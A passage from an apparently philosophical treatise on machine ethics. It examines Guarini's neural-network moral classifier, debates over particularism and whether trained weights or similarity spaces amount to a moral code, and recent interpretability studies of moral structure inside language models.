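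So the finding depends on the choice of measure, as Guarini accepts. He chose Mahalanobis distance because it doesn't require the cases to follow a normal distribution, and he knows of no research on which measure, if any, matches people's judgements of moral similarity. He is happy to use another if it turns out to be better. But this dependence makes the result about C rather weak. If the permissible cases were simply more varied than the impermissible ones, that alone could bring C closer to them, and we would learn nothing from it about abortion or violinists.

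C is also a favourable example, since it includes three kinds of relief from a burden. Guarini compares distances for a single highlighted case and then discusses killings to escape a burden as a class. Distances for all 37 of them, by two or three measures, would have made a much stronger argument.

### Contributory standards in the weights

Guarini explains the mismatch by pointing out that one set of weights produces the similarity space and another turns it into a verdict. He proposes that at both stages killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in its favour, but that freedom outweighs killing in the similarity space and the order reverses at the output.

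These are contributory standards of the weak kind, in which a feature always counts in the same direction but its weight can vary. To support this reading, Guarini considers two alternatives. On the first, killing counts in favour of an act and freedom from a burden counts against it. On the second, killing to escape a burden counts against an act as a single feature, and the killing and the escape contribute nothing separately.

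Guarini tested the action and the consequence separately. The training set had no cases without a motive or consequence, such as "Jack kills Jill", but the network classed these as impermissible when he presented them. He then replaced the action with an input that was new to the network, giving "Jill (blank) Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classed this as permissible. The first test rules out the idea that killing in general counts in favour of an act. Together, the tests suggest that killing counts against an act and freedom from an imposed burden counts in its favour when the two occur together.

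A defender of indivisible wholes could reply that the parts contribute when they are apart but not when they are combined. Guarini responds by appealing to the layout of the similarity space. He used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the cases differ most along the first axis, next most along the second, and so on. He drew each of the 326 cases as a cone so that the first 14 dimensions could be seen at once. The cone's position, width, height, tilt and colours each represented one or more dimensions.

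Along the first axis, every impermissible case was to the right of zero and every permissible case to the left, which is unsurprising because Guarini had trained the network to tell them apart. Within each group, cases were generally further to the right the more they involved killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents, and further to the left the more they involved self-defence, the relief of extreme suffering or freedom from a burden. On the fifth axis, permissible cases scored high if they involved freedom from a burden or saved many innocent lives, and higher still if they did both.

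This regularity would be hard to explain if the parts of a case made no independent difference. The network arranged the cases this way as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without being told which cases were alike. Guarini points out that children also pick up what is similar to what without detailed lessons.

His explanation of C is less secure than his argument against indivisible wholes. In the invented example above, suppose that the verdict depends only on the first coordinate, and that a positive value means "impermissible". The new case is impermissible but closer to the permissible cases by Mahalanobis distance, even though no feature's weight has changed between stages. This is possible because the verdict depends on only one direction in the space, while the distance depends on all of them. The hidden units don't produce a verdict, so freedom doesn't need to outweigh anything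 there. C may be close to the permissible cases only because it shares phrases with many of them.

Guarini considers one version of this worry, that the numbers of cases had skewed the result. He replies that cases of freedom from a burden were permissible exactly as often as impermissible. Equal numbers rule out the simplest explanation of that kind, but the two groups could still differ in how varied they are or in what else their members have in common.

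We can also reproduce the verdicts with fixed weights, which are simpler than weak contributory standards. Suppose that killing always counts −7, allowing to die −1, each kind of relief from a burden +2, and self-defence +9, and that an act is permissible if its total is positive and impermissible if it is negative. Then C is impermissible (−7 + 2 + 2 + 2 = −1), as is a bare killing (−7). Allowing somebody to die to escape a burden is permissible (−1 + 2 = +1), as is killing in self-defence (−7 + 9 = +2). Guarini says that he hasn't yet analysed whether some features alter the weight of others within the network.

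### Dancy's holism

Dancy is a holist about reasons, but he doesn't think that cases are indivisible wholes. Guarini distinguishes three kinds of holism, and some of his arguments against them are much stronger than others.

He calls the view that cases are indivisible wholes ultra holism. If the parts of a case don't matter, nothing could make one case more like a second than like a third. Three cases in such a similarity space would be best pictured as the corners of an equilateral triangle, each equally far from the others. A learner could not use that space to judge a new case, because the new case would be no closer to the acts it knew were right than to those it knew were wrong.

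Extreme holism is the view that features contribute separately, but that none tends to count one way or the other until we see it in context. Guarini argues that this also makes learning impossible. If we can infer nothing from killing or saving lives outside the cases where we met them, those cases don't help us judge a new combination of the two. We would have to store every verdict separately, in "massive lookup tables". This is close to Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from patterns, and it seems right for the same reason.

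Dancy's own view is moderate holism. He allows that killing has a default tendency to count against an act, but thinks other features can cancel or reverse that tendency. An explanation is needed only when a feature doesn't count in its default way. Guarini tests this idea with three versions of a case in which a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In the first, they can save themselves only by killing him. In the second, they can get out by wounding him gravely. In the third, they only have to ask him to make an effort, and he frees himself.

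Even if we think all three acts are permissible, the killing is much more like the wounding than like the polite request. Guarini argues that this is because killing and wounding still count against the acts, even though the lives saved count for more. If saving lives had cancelled the force of killing, the killing should seem as innocent as the request. He adds that colleagues often ask him to explain why killing still counts against the act in that case. So a feature that behaves in its default way may need an explanation, and Dancy can't identify defaults by asking which features behave in ways that need no explanation.

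This is a good objection to Dancy's test for defaults, but it doesn't refute moderate holism. Dancy can agree that killing keeps its force in the cave and still say that illegality loses or reverses its force in a protest. He claims only that some features can count for an act in one case and against it in another, which is compatible with Guarini's example of a feature that doesn't change in this way.

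The network doesn't settle the matter either, because Guarini chose its training cases. None of the cases he describes requires a feature to count for one act and against another, as illegality does in Dancy's example. A network trained only on features that always count the same way will naturally learn to treat them that way. If he had included some illegal protests among the 59 training cases, with suitable verdicts, the network might have learned a reversal just as readily. The experiment shows that a network can learn some moral verdicts in a way that contributory standards describe well, but it can't show that all moral reasons work that way.

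### Standards that people can use

Guarini allows that the way a feature counts can depend on what else is true. A promise normally gives you a reason to do what you promised, but not if doing it has become impossible through no fault of yours. The impossibility is a disabler, a condition that stops a feature from counting. An enabler is a condition that must hold for a feature to count at all. Other conditions change only how much a feature counts. Guarini calls them amplifiers if they increase its weight and attenuators if they reduce it.

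The same condition may make a killing worse in one case and less bad in another. If bank robbers plan in detail how they will kill the tellers, the planning makes the killing worse. An army defending its country may also plan its killing in detail to stay within the laws of war, and this planning may make the killing less bad because it stops the soldiers from getting out of hand. Guarini doesn't expect everybody to share these intuitions. He uses them to show how much the weight of a reason could vary while its direction stayed the same.

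A standard becomes useless if its lists of conditions grow too long. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini uses the idea of surveyability to set a limit. A claim or list is surveyable if a person can use it as a premise in practical reasoning, so a surveyable standard can be only so long and so complex. He gives no maximum length, and presumably it differs from person to person.

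If nobody could survey all the amplifiers and attenuators for killing, we could still reason from "killing counts against an act" and judge how much it counts in each case. But if nobody could survey the enablers and disablers, we would often not know whether killing counted against the act at all. Some immensely long principle about killing might still be true, but nobody could use it. Guarini therefore calls something a "standard" only if people can use it, and concludes that an unsurveyable list of enablers and disablers would count in favour of particularism.

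He also describes a possibility between the two camps. A mathematical description of a similarity space might show that certain features tend strongly to count one way. There might also be evidence that nobody could learn the space without such tendencies, even though any list of their exceptions would be too long to state in ordinary language. Moral learning would then need generality, as generalists claim, but we couldn't put that generality into usable principles, as particularists claim. Guarini doesn't claim that his classifier is like this, and with only 18 phrases it is very unlikely to be.

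Guarini's position on total standards is clearer. He rejects the idea that an argument from analogy relies on an unstated, exceptionless rule from which both verdicts follow. Two cases can be close together in a similarity space because many features affect them in the same way, and a person can be sensitive to that closeness without having a rule from which to deduce the verdicts. The network's contributory standards are implicit in that they describe how its weights behave, though nobody has written them down. This leaves open whether such standards amount to a code.

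### Changing a verdict

The classifier can't detect that two of its verdicts are hard to reconcile, as Thomson's readers did when they changed their minds. Training on different verdicts could produce a different network, but that isn't the same as detecting a conflict between them. Wallach reports the same limitation in the first network, which could not work out a principle or give a rationale for its classifications. Guarini thought that a more complete artificial moral agent would need to do so.

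People usually test a pair of verdicts by finding cases that differ in as few respects as possible. Suppose Jill escapes an imposed burden in two cases, by killing Jack in one and by allowing him to die in the other. If she thinks only the second is permissible, somebody can ask what makes the difference. She might answer that killing is worse than allowing to die, or she might find no answer and change one of the verdicts. If she gives that answer, she has stated a contributory standard, which she can test on other pairs of cases to see whether she still believes it. This is why Guarini thinks particularists underestimate principles, even if people can classify most cases without consulting any.

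Guarini sketches how the two levels might work together in a person. A fast, unreflective process classifies cases and places them in a similarity space, much as the network does. A slower process, which uses language, has some access to the results. In his example, a person at first judges abortion after rape impermissible and disconnecting the violinist permissible. When Thomson compares the cases, the person strongly senses that they are alike, because they are close in the space, but doesn't know why. It would be incoherent to admit the similarity and still treat the cases differently without a reason, so the person looks for one or changes one of the judgments.

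This would explain why the violinist example surprises people. They can be wrong about the standards implicit in their own judgements, and a new example can show them that they are. The explanation is speculative, since the network contains no second process and nobody has shown that people's similarity spaces contain a case like C. But it suggests that people whose verdict on a case conflicts with their sense of what it resembles should be easier to persuade about that case than people for whom the two agree.

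The sense of similarity doesn't settle which verdict to revise. A reader who is certain that abortion is wrong could conclude that the person connected to the violinist has to stay connected. Guarini says that two people in an argument reason from the case they agree on to the disputed one. For somebody thinking alone, he suggests that the discrepancy may show which verdict to revise. C is classed with the impermissible cases but lies closer to the permissible ones, so the verdict on C should change. This may well describe what people tend to do, but it is doubtful as advice, because a person's similarity space may be as badly formed as their verdicts.

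Explicit reasoning can also handle only a limited number of comparisons. Guarini imagines somebody who wants to make all their judgements of similarity consistent. With 100 cases there are 100³, or a million, comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Using a truth table to check that they are all consistent would take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 steps. Even 100 comparisons would take about 10³⁰ steps, and the universe is only about 10¹⁷ seconds old. Much quicker methods work for many sets of statements, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but nobody consciously reviews a million comparisons.

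He thinks lawyers show what people do instead. Each lawyer cites a precedent that resembles the disputed case, and one may win by showing that her reading fits better with a range of earlier decisions. The court must be able to survey that range to follow the argument. A computer would be little use to the judge if it reported only that one verdict made its whole set of cases more coherent than the other did. It would help more if it named the precedent that mattered and explained away the apparent differences. The classifier does neither, because it outputs only a number between −1 and 1.

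### Verdicts that depend on order

A network that processes a case phrase by phrase may classify it differently if the phrases come in a different order. In *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (2016), Guarini and Benko compared two networks that classify moral situations, only one of which was subject to these order effects. That network learned better and handled noisy inputs better. They suggest that a mechanism which sometimes causes a local failure of intelligence may be worth having for its other benefits.

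This is a reasonable hypothesis about human minds, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on a network's verdicts, because whether Jill acted rightly can't depend on whether the input lists her motive before or after the consequences. The problem resembles the bias about Jack and Jill in the first experiment. In both, something that everyone agrees is morally irrelevant can change the network's answer, and good average performance doesn't rule this out.

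### What the inputs already decide

The classifier's small vocabulary makes its task much easier than moral judgement usually is. If a case could contain any combination of the six motives and eight consequences, there would be 2 × 2 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 possible cases, including many absurd ones. That is far more than the 59 training cases, but every possible case is built from the same 18 phrases. The network never receives a consideration that it wasn't trained on, apart from Guarini's blank.

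A more serious difficulty is that choosing the phrases that describe a case already requires judgement. Suppose that Jill shoots Jack as he climbs through her window at night. Whether she acted in self-defence depends on whether she had reason to fear him, whether she could have got away and whether she used more force than she needed. Someone has to answer these questions before entering the phrase "in self-defence". "Innocent" and "imposed burden" require similar judgements. People who agree that pregnancy after rape is an imposed burden may disagree about whether pregnancy after failed contraception is one, and this may explain much of their disagreement about abortion.

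This limits what the experiments can show about McDowell's claim that every moral formula produces hard cases. The classifier is applied only after a person has decided how the terms apply, so its success is compatible with that claim. It is also compatible with the shapelessness of moral concepts, since a pattern among acts described as vengeful or self-defensive needn't be one that anyone could state in non-moral terms.

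Guarini acknowledges that he gave the network the features it was meant to use, and he illustrates what this leaves out with two cases. In one, Jack rapes Jill, and in the other, Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions share no phrase, so a network that compared only their phrases would find no particular resemblance. Someone who understands the idea of autonomy sees at once that both acts violate it. A person who has just learned the idea may suddenly see many old cases differently, whereas the network would have to train again on new descriptions of them. Guarini doubts that such retraining could explain how quickly people's views change.

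Guarini suggests adding a second system that would read a case, infer that it involves a violation of autonomy, and add this to the description passed to the classifier. He calls the proposal "very sketchy", partly because our moral verdict on a case may also influence whether we think autonomy is at stake, in which case the two systems could not work one after the other. His work also inspired a larger proposal. According to *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), Howard and Muntean proposed to develop artificial virtues by combining neural networks with evolutionary computation, which improves programs through variation and selection. They reported only fragmentary results, from networks that learned to spot anomalies in moral data, and it remains unclear how their agents would work outside classification tasks like Guarini's.

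Guarini's second system would have to recognise a violation of autonomy in an ordinary description of what people did, or in camera and microphone recordings. Most of the difficulty that led philosophers to doubt moral codes would then be in that system, and the classifier would only have to weigh its inputs.

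## Whether trained weights and similarity spaces count as a code

If every unit in Guarini's classifier connects to every unit in the next layer, the trained network has 792 weights, not counting any bias terms. Anyone with a calculator could use these weights to work out the network's verdict on each of the 65,536 cases that its phrases can describe. In that respect the weights resemble a code, but nobody could learn from them why it is wrong to kill for money.

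### Four senses of "code"

People who deny that anyone could codify ethics may be denying the existence of any of these:

- a procedure, meaning finite instructions that a machine could carry out without judgement
- a usable statement, short and simple enough for a person to reason from (Guarini's word is "surveyable")
- an outsider's statement, in non-moral terms, which somebody could apply without sharing the moral outlook it describes
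- a guiding principle, which the agent actually follows and which explains why the verdict is right

"Add 2" is arguably a code in all four senses, so the number series doesn't help distinguish them. In ethics, a rule can be a code in some senses but not others. "Be fair", for example, is a usable statement, but no machine could carry it out as it stands.

A network with fixed weights is plainly a procedure, but it codifies ethics only as far as its verdicts match those a morally competent person would give. It is also plainly not a usable statement. The contributory standards that Guarini found implicit in his network are usable, but they only summarise the weights and don't settle a verdict.

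Whether a network provides a statement that an outsider could use depends on its inputs. Before anyone can run Guarini's classifier, somebody has to decide that Jill acted "in self-defence", and an outsider may not be able to. A network that worked from video recordings would not need that judgement as an input. If its verdicts about courage were right in every case, an outsider could use it to identify courageous acts in new cases, which McDowell argues no outsider could do.

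Some of McDowell's arguments therefore threaten networks more than others. *Virtue and Reason* argues against a formula that a person could state and use as a premise, and trained weights are not such a formula. It doesn't deny that a predictive procedure might exist, since McDowell allows that a scientist might predict the pupil's next number from his brain. His later claim that moral concepts are shapeless is more threatening because, if true, it would rule out a network that starts from pixels and classifies every cruel act correctly.

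Whether a network has a guiding principle is harder to settle, and it depends partly on how different similarity is from a rule.

### Turning prototypes into a rule

In the boxing example, the learner's permissible prototype scored 0.2 for harm and 0.9 for consent, and the wrong prototype scored 0.9 and 0.1. The learner put each new act with the nearer one. If an act scores h for harm and c for consent, it is nearer to the permissible prototype when

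(h − 0.2)² + (c − 0.9)² < (h − 0.9)² + (c − 0.1)²

Multiplying out the brackets gives

h² − 0.4h + 0.04 + c² − 1.8c + 0.81 < h² − 1.8h + 0.81 + c² − 0.2c + 0.01

Both sides contain h² and c², so these cancel. Collecting what is left, we get

1.6c − 1.4h > 0.03

So a learner who compares acts with prototypes and a learner who applies the rule "permissible if 1.6 × consent − 1.4 × harm > 0.03" will agree about every possible act. For the boxing match, the total is 1.12 − 0.84 = 0.28, which is above 0.03, so the match counts as permissible. When the reporter lowers the score for consent to 0.4, the total falls to −0.20 and the match counts as wrong.

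Her colleague counts differences in harm five times as much, which amounts to using the rule 1.6c − 7h > −3.05. Churchland would say the two measure similarity differently, but we could equally say they give harm different weights.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, show that the same cancellation works for any number of features. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of features f(x), and the two prototypes are the lists P and W. Then x is nearer to P when

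2(P − W) · f(x) > P · P − W · W

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With the boxing prototypes, this gives the rule we have just derived.

Snell and colleagues' networks learn f from examples instead of receiving scores for harm and consent. For photographs of 84 by 84 pixels, f(x) has 1,600 entries. Given five labelled photographs of each of five new kinds of object, the network classified further photographs correctly about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The researchers suggest that such a simple final rule is enough because the network can learn all the necessary complexity as part of f.

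A rule still exists when the features are learned, but it is no longer usable because its terms are 1,600 numbers that nobody has named. The boundary is flat in the space of learned features, but in the space of the original pixels it may twist in ways no one could describe. The rule has still come closer to an outsider's statement in one respect. It starts from pixels, so nobody has to judge how much consent there was before applying it.

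The boundary can also curve within the feature space. Mahalanobis distance, which Guarini used, makes allowance for how varied a group is. Suppose the permissible acts are more varied than the wrong ones, so that we divide the squared distance to the permissible prototype by 4. The squares no longer cancel, and an act is now permissible when

3h² + 3c² − 6.8h + c + 2.43 > 0

For scores between 0 and 1, more harm always lowers this total, but at a rate of 6.8 when there is almost no harm and only 0.8 when harm is close to 1. Harm therefore always counts against an act, but its weight varies, as in Guarini's weak contributory standards. Guarini leaves a feature's weight in each case to judgement, whereas here a short formula determines it. Varying weights make a moral outlook uncodifiable only if there is no short enough description of how they vary.

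### Fitting a rule and following one

If every measure of similarity can be written as a rule, the contrast between the two may seem empty. The psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, point out that any rule can also be written as a measure of similarity. Two cases are at distance 0 if the rule gives the same output for both, and at distance 1 if it doesn't. Someone who applies the rule can then be described as going by similarity.

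Hahn and Chater nevertheless think that the contrast is real, because it concerns what happens inside the person or machine. Someone who applies the rule "if it barks and is furry, it's a dog" checks whether a new animal fully meets a condition that leaves out most of the animal's details. Someone who goes by similarity compares the new animal with a remembered dog in equal detail, and a partial match will do. The two may agree about every animal they meet. But they will probably differ in how they learned to classify animals, in how easily they can change, and in what happens when they can't see the animal clearly. (Tenenbaum treats both methods as special cases of Bayesian learning, though he allows that the distinction may still be useful for describing how people approximate it.)

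This lets us separate following a rule from merely behaving as a rule describes. A motorist follows a rule when she stops at a red light because she knows the law. Newton's laws describe the planets' motion very well, but the planets don't follow them in this sense. On this view, the boxing learner doesn't follow the rule about 1.6 and 1.4, although the rule fits each of its verdicts.

According to Hahn and Chater, networks like Guarini's neither follow rules nor rely on similarity. They don't store training cases to compare a new case with, or conditions for it to meet. Activity flows from the inputs through the weights to the output. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, but the network doesn't compare the inputs.

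If this is right, it supports the second premise of the escape, that a trained network does not apply moral rules. But it also makes it harder to say that even a well-trained network exercises judgement, if judging means being guided by reasons.

### The dilemma about finite procedures

Turing (1950) considered an early relative of this objection. People had argued that human beings cannot be machines because nobody could write rules telling a person what to do in every conceivable circumstance. Turing agreed that nobody could write such rules. A driver may have rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. It is perhaps safest to stop, but that decision may cause another difficulty later.

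Turing replied that they were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A person can be conscious of a rule of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", and act on it. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to the body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The absence of complete rules of conduct doesn't show that there are no complete laws of behaviour, and we could never be sure we had searched long enough to rule them out. Turing had written a small program for the computer in Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried.

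His distinction creates a dilemma for anyone who uses the uncodifiability thesis against machines. If the thesis means that no finite procedure could give a good judge's verdicts, it counts against the judge's own brain as much as against a network, provided that a computer could in principle reproduce what the brain does. If it means only that no usable statement could give those verdicts, networks escape the objection, but so does a computer that searches a rulebook with a billion entries, which is the sort of machine the objection was supposed to rule out.

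A computer doesn't have to reproduce a particular judge's brain to judge as well as she does. Turing accepted that the nervous system doesn't work in discrete steps, and that a small error about one nerve impulse might make a large difference later. But a digital computer can imitate a continuous machine without matching each of its answers. If asked for the value of pi, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an observer would find it hard to tell the two machines apart. An opponent who denies that a computer could reproduce what a brain does would still have to show that good judgement depends on something in the brain that no computer can even approximate, and McDowell's discussion of rules doesn't show this.

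A procedure running in a brain isn't a codification of ethics, because it produces the judge's mistakes along with her insights. The same is true of a network's weights, so this point gives no reason to trust the judge but not the network.

The claim that no finite procedure exists is also implausible for a simpler reason. Suppose we describe each case in 280 characters, using only 26 letters and the space. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ such descriptions, but the number is finite, so if each description has a correct verdict, a finite table lists them all. As we have seen, such a table is not a code, so the question is how short a procedure can be while still covering the cases. Guarini's network uses 792 numbers to do what would take a table 65,536 lines. If a computer could reproduce a good judge's brain, it would compress the 10⁴⁰⁰-line table by a far larger factor.

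The billion-entry rulebook is the more awkward half of the dilemma for defenders of networks. Their best reply is that nobody could write it. Graff's programmer has to foresee the lucid patient and the bullying relatives, and then define "bullying", whereas someone training a network only needs enough verdicts on cases. This is a large practical advantage, but relying on it concedes that the problem with rules was the difficulty of writing them, which better engineering might overcome.

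The advantage also disappears once the network exists. A program could run Guarini's classifier on all 65,536 cases and print the results as a rulebook with one entry per case. The rulebook and the classifier would always give the same verdicts, so it would be strange if only the classifier judged well. Anyone who thinks one judges better than the other must believe that how a verdict is reached matters, as well as what the verdict is.

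An opponent of machines might propose a reading between the two, on which no procedure of any length that starts from non-moral descriptions gets every case right. This would apply to both the rulebook and a network that works from video, without making any claim about what people can state or use. But a human brain also starts from non-moral inputs, light and sound, so on this reading too the opponent has to show that no computer could reproduce what the brain does.

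### Principles built into a mind's structure

Hahn and Chater assume that following a rule requires representing it. Horgan and Timmons (2007), in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, reject this requirement for moral principles. They are arguing against the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people mostly judge by gut feeling and make up their reasons afterwards. Horgan and Timmons argue that the information in moral principles is part of the standing structure of a person's mind and helps cause her judgements automatically, without her having to call the principle to mind. If so, the reasons she gives later may be her real ones.

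Horgan and Timmons write about people, but the suggestion would also cover networks. If a principle can operate in a mind that never represents it, then "killing counts against an act" may operate in Guarini's classifier. The second premise of the escape would then be false in an important sense, because the network would apply moral principles without containing a statement of them.

Hahn and Chater consider a system built so that whenever it contains "if P then Q" and P, it adds Q. They deny that the system follows a rule of inference, because the rule only describes how it works. If fitting such a description were enough, they argue, the planets would count as following Newton's laws.

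The comparison with planets seems too hasty when applied to people. Unlike a planet, a person who acts on a built-in principle can usually state something like it when asked, and can see that she has misapplied it when a friend points out what she overlooked. Guarini's classifier is more like a planet in this respect, because it can only output a number between −1 and 1. A language model can give reasons, but Haidt's worry applies again, because those reasons may have nothing to do with what produced the verdict.

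Horgan and Timmons support their view by observing that, when people give reasons for a moral judgement, the reasons don't conflict with their experience of making it. This is weak evidence even in the case of people, since someone who makes up a reason without realising it will presumably find no conflict either. For a language model, we would need to look at what happens inside it.

Built-in principles might not form a code anyway. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Horgan and Timmons begin from the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in cognitive science. A system that applies programmed rules to stored representations has trouble working out which of those representations are relevant to what it is doing. They argue that this difficulty favours the view that exceptionless principles cannot capture the whole of morality, and that people can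 master morality without them. The difficulty is certainly evidence against designing a mind this way. But today's language models are finite procedures too, and they often pick out what is relevant in a long conversation. So the frame problem doesn't show that no procedure could do this, though it may help to explain why nobody managed to write one by hand.

Horgan and another philosopher, John Tienson, suggested that a network might have representations without rules for manipulating them. The "Syntactic Argument" against this is that every unit obeys an exact rule, and representations are patterns of activity across the units, so the rules for the units must fix which representation leads to which. Horgan and Tienson answered that many different patterns can count as the same representation. To illustrate, "Jill lied" might be one pattern when she lied to a friend and another when she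 lied to a burglar. If the two patterns lead to different verdicts, the exact rules for the units don't yield an exceptionless rule about lying. *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* (1994) rejects this answer. We could always write a rule that names each pattern separately, but it would be a rule about patterns of activity, so it would give us a procedure without a moral principle.

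Perhaps, then, machine learning has separated generalisation from principles. People have usually wanted a generalisation to simplify a mass of cases, and to be something they could understand and apply themselves. A model that estimates the price of second-hand cars from several hundred details need not do any of this, yet it can estimate prices for cars that were not in its training data. It doesn't reduce the cars to one or two common factors, and only the model can apply what it has learned. To someone who thinks good judgement consists in close attention to particulars, this may sound much closer to ethics than a list of commandments does.

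This fairly describes what such models do, but it is less clear that working this way brings them closer to the sort of attention Nussbaum admires. A model may depend on details as irrelevant as the killer's name, as Guarini's first network could. It also passes every case through the same formula, which is as general as a rule can be. Only the number of details the formula takes in has changed. That affects how good the verdicts are, but the formula is still a procedure.

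### Reading moral structure out of language models

Whether moral principles operate inside a network is partly an empirical question, and in 2026 several researchers looked for moral structure inside language models. If they could read a short rule out of the weights, a trained model might contain a usable statement after all. If they could also show that the rule produced the model's verdicts, the rule would meet part of the requirement for a guiding principle.

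*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined the OLMo models, which are small and openly available. It used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish sentences about that concern from neutral sentences on the same topic. A probe multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in one layer of the model's activity by a weight, adds the products and applies a threshold. It has the same form as the rule about harm and consent, but with 2,048 terms instead of two.

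A probe's weights define a direction in the model's space. The similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.26 among the six moral directions and 0.013 among six non-moral ones, such as those for tense and sentiment. So the model doesn't represent all moral matters in the same way, but the moral directions have something in common. That might be emotional charge, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

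Moral Foundations Theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and the other three concerns in another. The directions showed no sign of this grouping, but with only six directions, no result could have reached the usual level of statistical significance.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours of agony. The directions for the two concerns accounted for only about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma, compared with about 4 per cent for concerns that the dilemma didn't involve. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict itself. Some of the other 88 per cent may be noise, since each dilemma probe fitted 2,049 numbers to only 16 pairs of sentences.

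These probes provide terms in which someone might state a rule, but not the rule itself. They separate moral sentences from neutral ones without distinguishing right acts from wrong ones, so we could know all six directions exactly and still not know whether the model's verdict would favor the nurse. The probes also don't show that the model uses the directions to reach a verdict.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity with its verdicts. They gave 54 moral prompts to Llama, a language model from Meta, and used a tool that lists the most relevant neurons for each prompt and briefly describes what each neuron responds to. About 5 per cent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third on the list for prompts about a runaway trolley and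 ninth for the other prompts.

All 31 trolley prompts set one life against five and varied only the mechanism for diverting the trolley or who the people were. If the model had followed the principle "save the greater number", it would have recommended intervening every time. It recommended intervening in 19 cases, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. So that principle, though usable, doesn't summarise the model's verdicts. However, the researchers kept only one response to each prompt, and some of the indefinite answers may reflect trained caution about such questions.

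Dasdan and colleagues caution that a neuron with an ethical description may have no effect on a model's verdict, and that much moral reasoning may occur in neurons whose descriptions don't mention ethics. Testing this requires changing the neurons' activity and checking whether the verdict changes. They report that other researchers have changed a model's answers by pushing its activity along directions linked to moral foundations. This is evidence that the directions help to cause the answers. But a guiding principle must also justify the answers, and something can cause an answer without justifying it, as when a glass of wine changes a person's moral verdict.

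The clearest example of a readable moral rule inside a network comes from Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*. The network chooses between two workshops, which help different numbers of people, when the organisers may already have committed themselves to one. It reads a description of each workshop, works out how many people it would help and whether there was a promise or a more formal pledge, and calculates

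score = number of people helped + weight of the commitment

The network learned weights of about 12.04 for a promise and 24.07 for a pledge, so it keeps a promise unless the other workshop would help at least 13 more people. This is a usable statement of how the network weighs promises against the number of people helped. It is also slightly alarming, because Ji trained the network to honour the stronger commitment however many people the alternative would help. The learned rule presumably agreed with that policy on every training case, and would depart from it only where the gap in people helped was larger. Anyone who reads the weights can see this departure, which tests on similar cases would have missed.

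Ji then reduced the weights to 2.5 for a promise and 4.5 for a pledge. The edited network broke an ordinary promise whenever the other workshop helped three to six more people, and kept promises as often as before when the difference was one or two. With pledges, it chose the larger group in 83 per cent of the cases where the new weights required it. It failed in the rest because it misread a number, sometimes taking a room number for the number of people. The behaviour therefore changed almost exactly as the rule predicts, which is good evidence that the rule produced the network's choices and did not merely fit them.

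But Ji had designed the network to be readable. It learned to identify commitments and numbers because Ji trained it to, and its last step could only add them up. Ji leaves open whether anyone could find and edit such a rule in a model that was not built around it.

Another of Ji's experiments shows how easily behaviour can mislead someone looking for a principle. Ji altered a simpler network so that it processed the question of which workshop to choose as if it were "Which option helps more people?" When keeping a promise conflicted with helping a larger group, the network went from never choosing the larger group to always choosing it, and it still answered the factual questions correctly. It now broke a promise to four people to help five, so it had not learned to weigh promises against numbers, even though its priorities seemed to have changed.

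Ji also tried to identify a learned rule from the weights of networks that were not designed to display it. These networks played a game with colour words and learned a made-up rule, such as answering "neutral" whenever a certain nonsense word appeared. Ji gave a classifier summaries of the weights and tested whether it could tell which of two rules a network had been trained on. It was right 45.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The networks had learned their rules badly, and none of the 12 training runs reached the standard Ji had set in advance, so there may have been little in the weights to find. The failure doesn't show that rules are unreadable in ordinary networks. But the success with promises is still the only one of these results in which somebody read a moral rule from the weights and confirmed it by changing them, and in that case the rule's place in the network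 was known from the start.

### Written values for trained models

Developers of language models use examples in training, along with a document describing how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI says models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

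That last clause fits McDowell's view. People at OpenAI can use the document as a statement, arguing about it and revising it much as Clark said people do with maxims. But it isn't a procedure, since no machine could get from "harm minimisation" to a verdict without judging what counts as harm and how much of it is too much. The trained weights are a procedure that produces verdicts, but nobody can use them as a statement. OpenAI needs both, and it can't yet check that they agree by reading the weights.

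The document also contains examples, which are supposed to convey what the general statements leave out. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new version is mostly an improvement in its details, but complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer. These examples therefore don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a difficult case. A model trained only to avoid harm and one trained only to follow instructions could both get such an example right, then give different answers the first time those two aims conflicted.

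## Whether inductive bias can fix the correct answer in new cases

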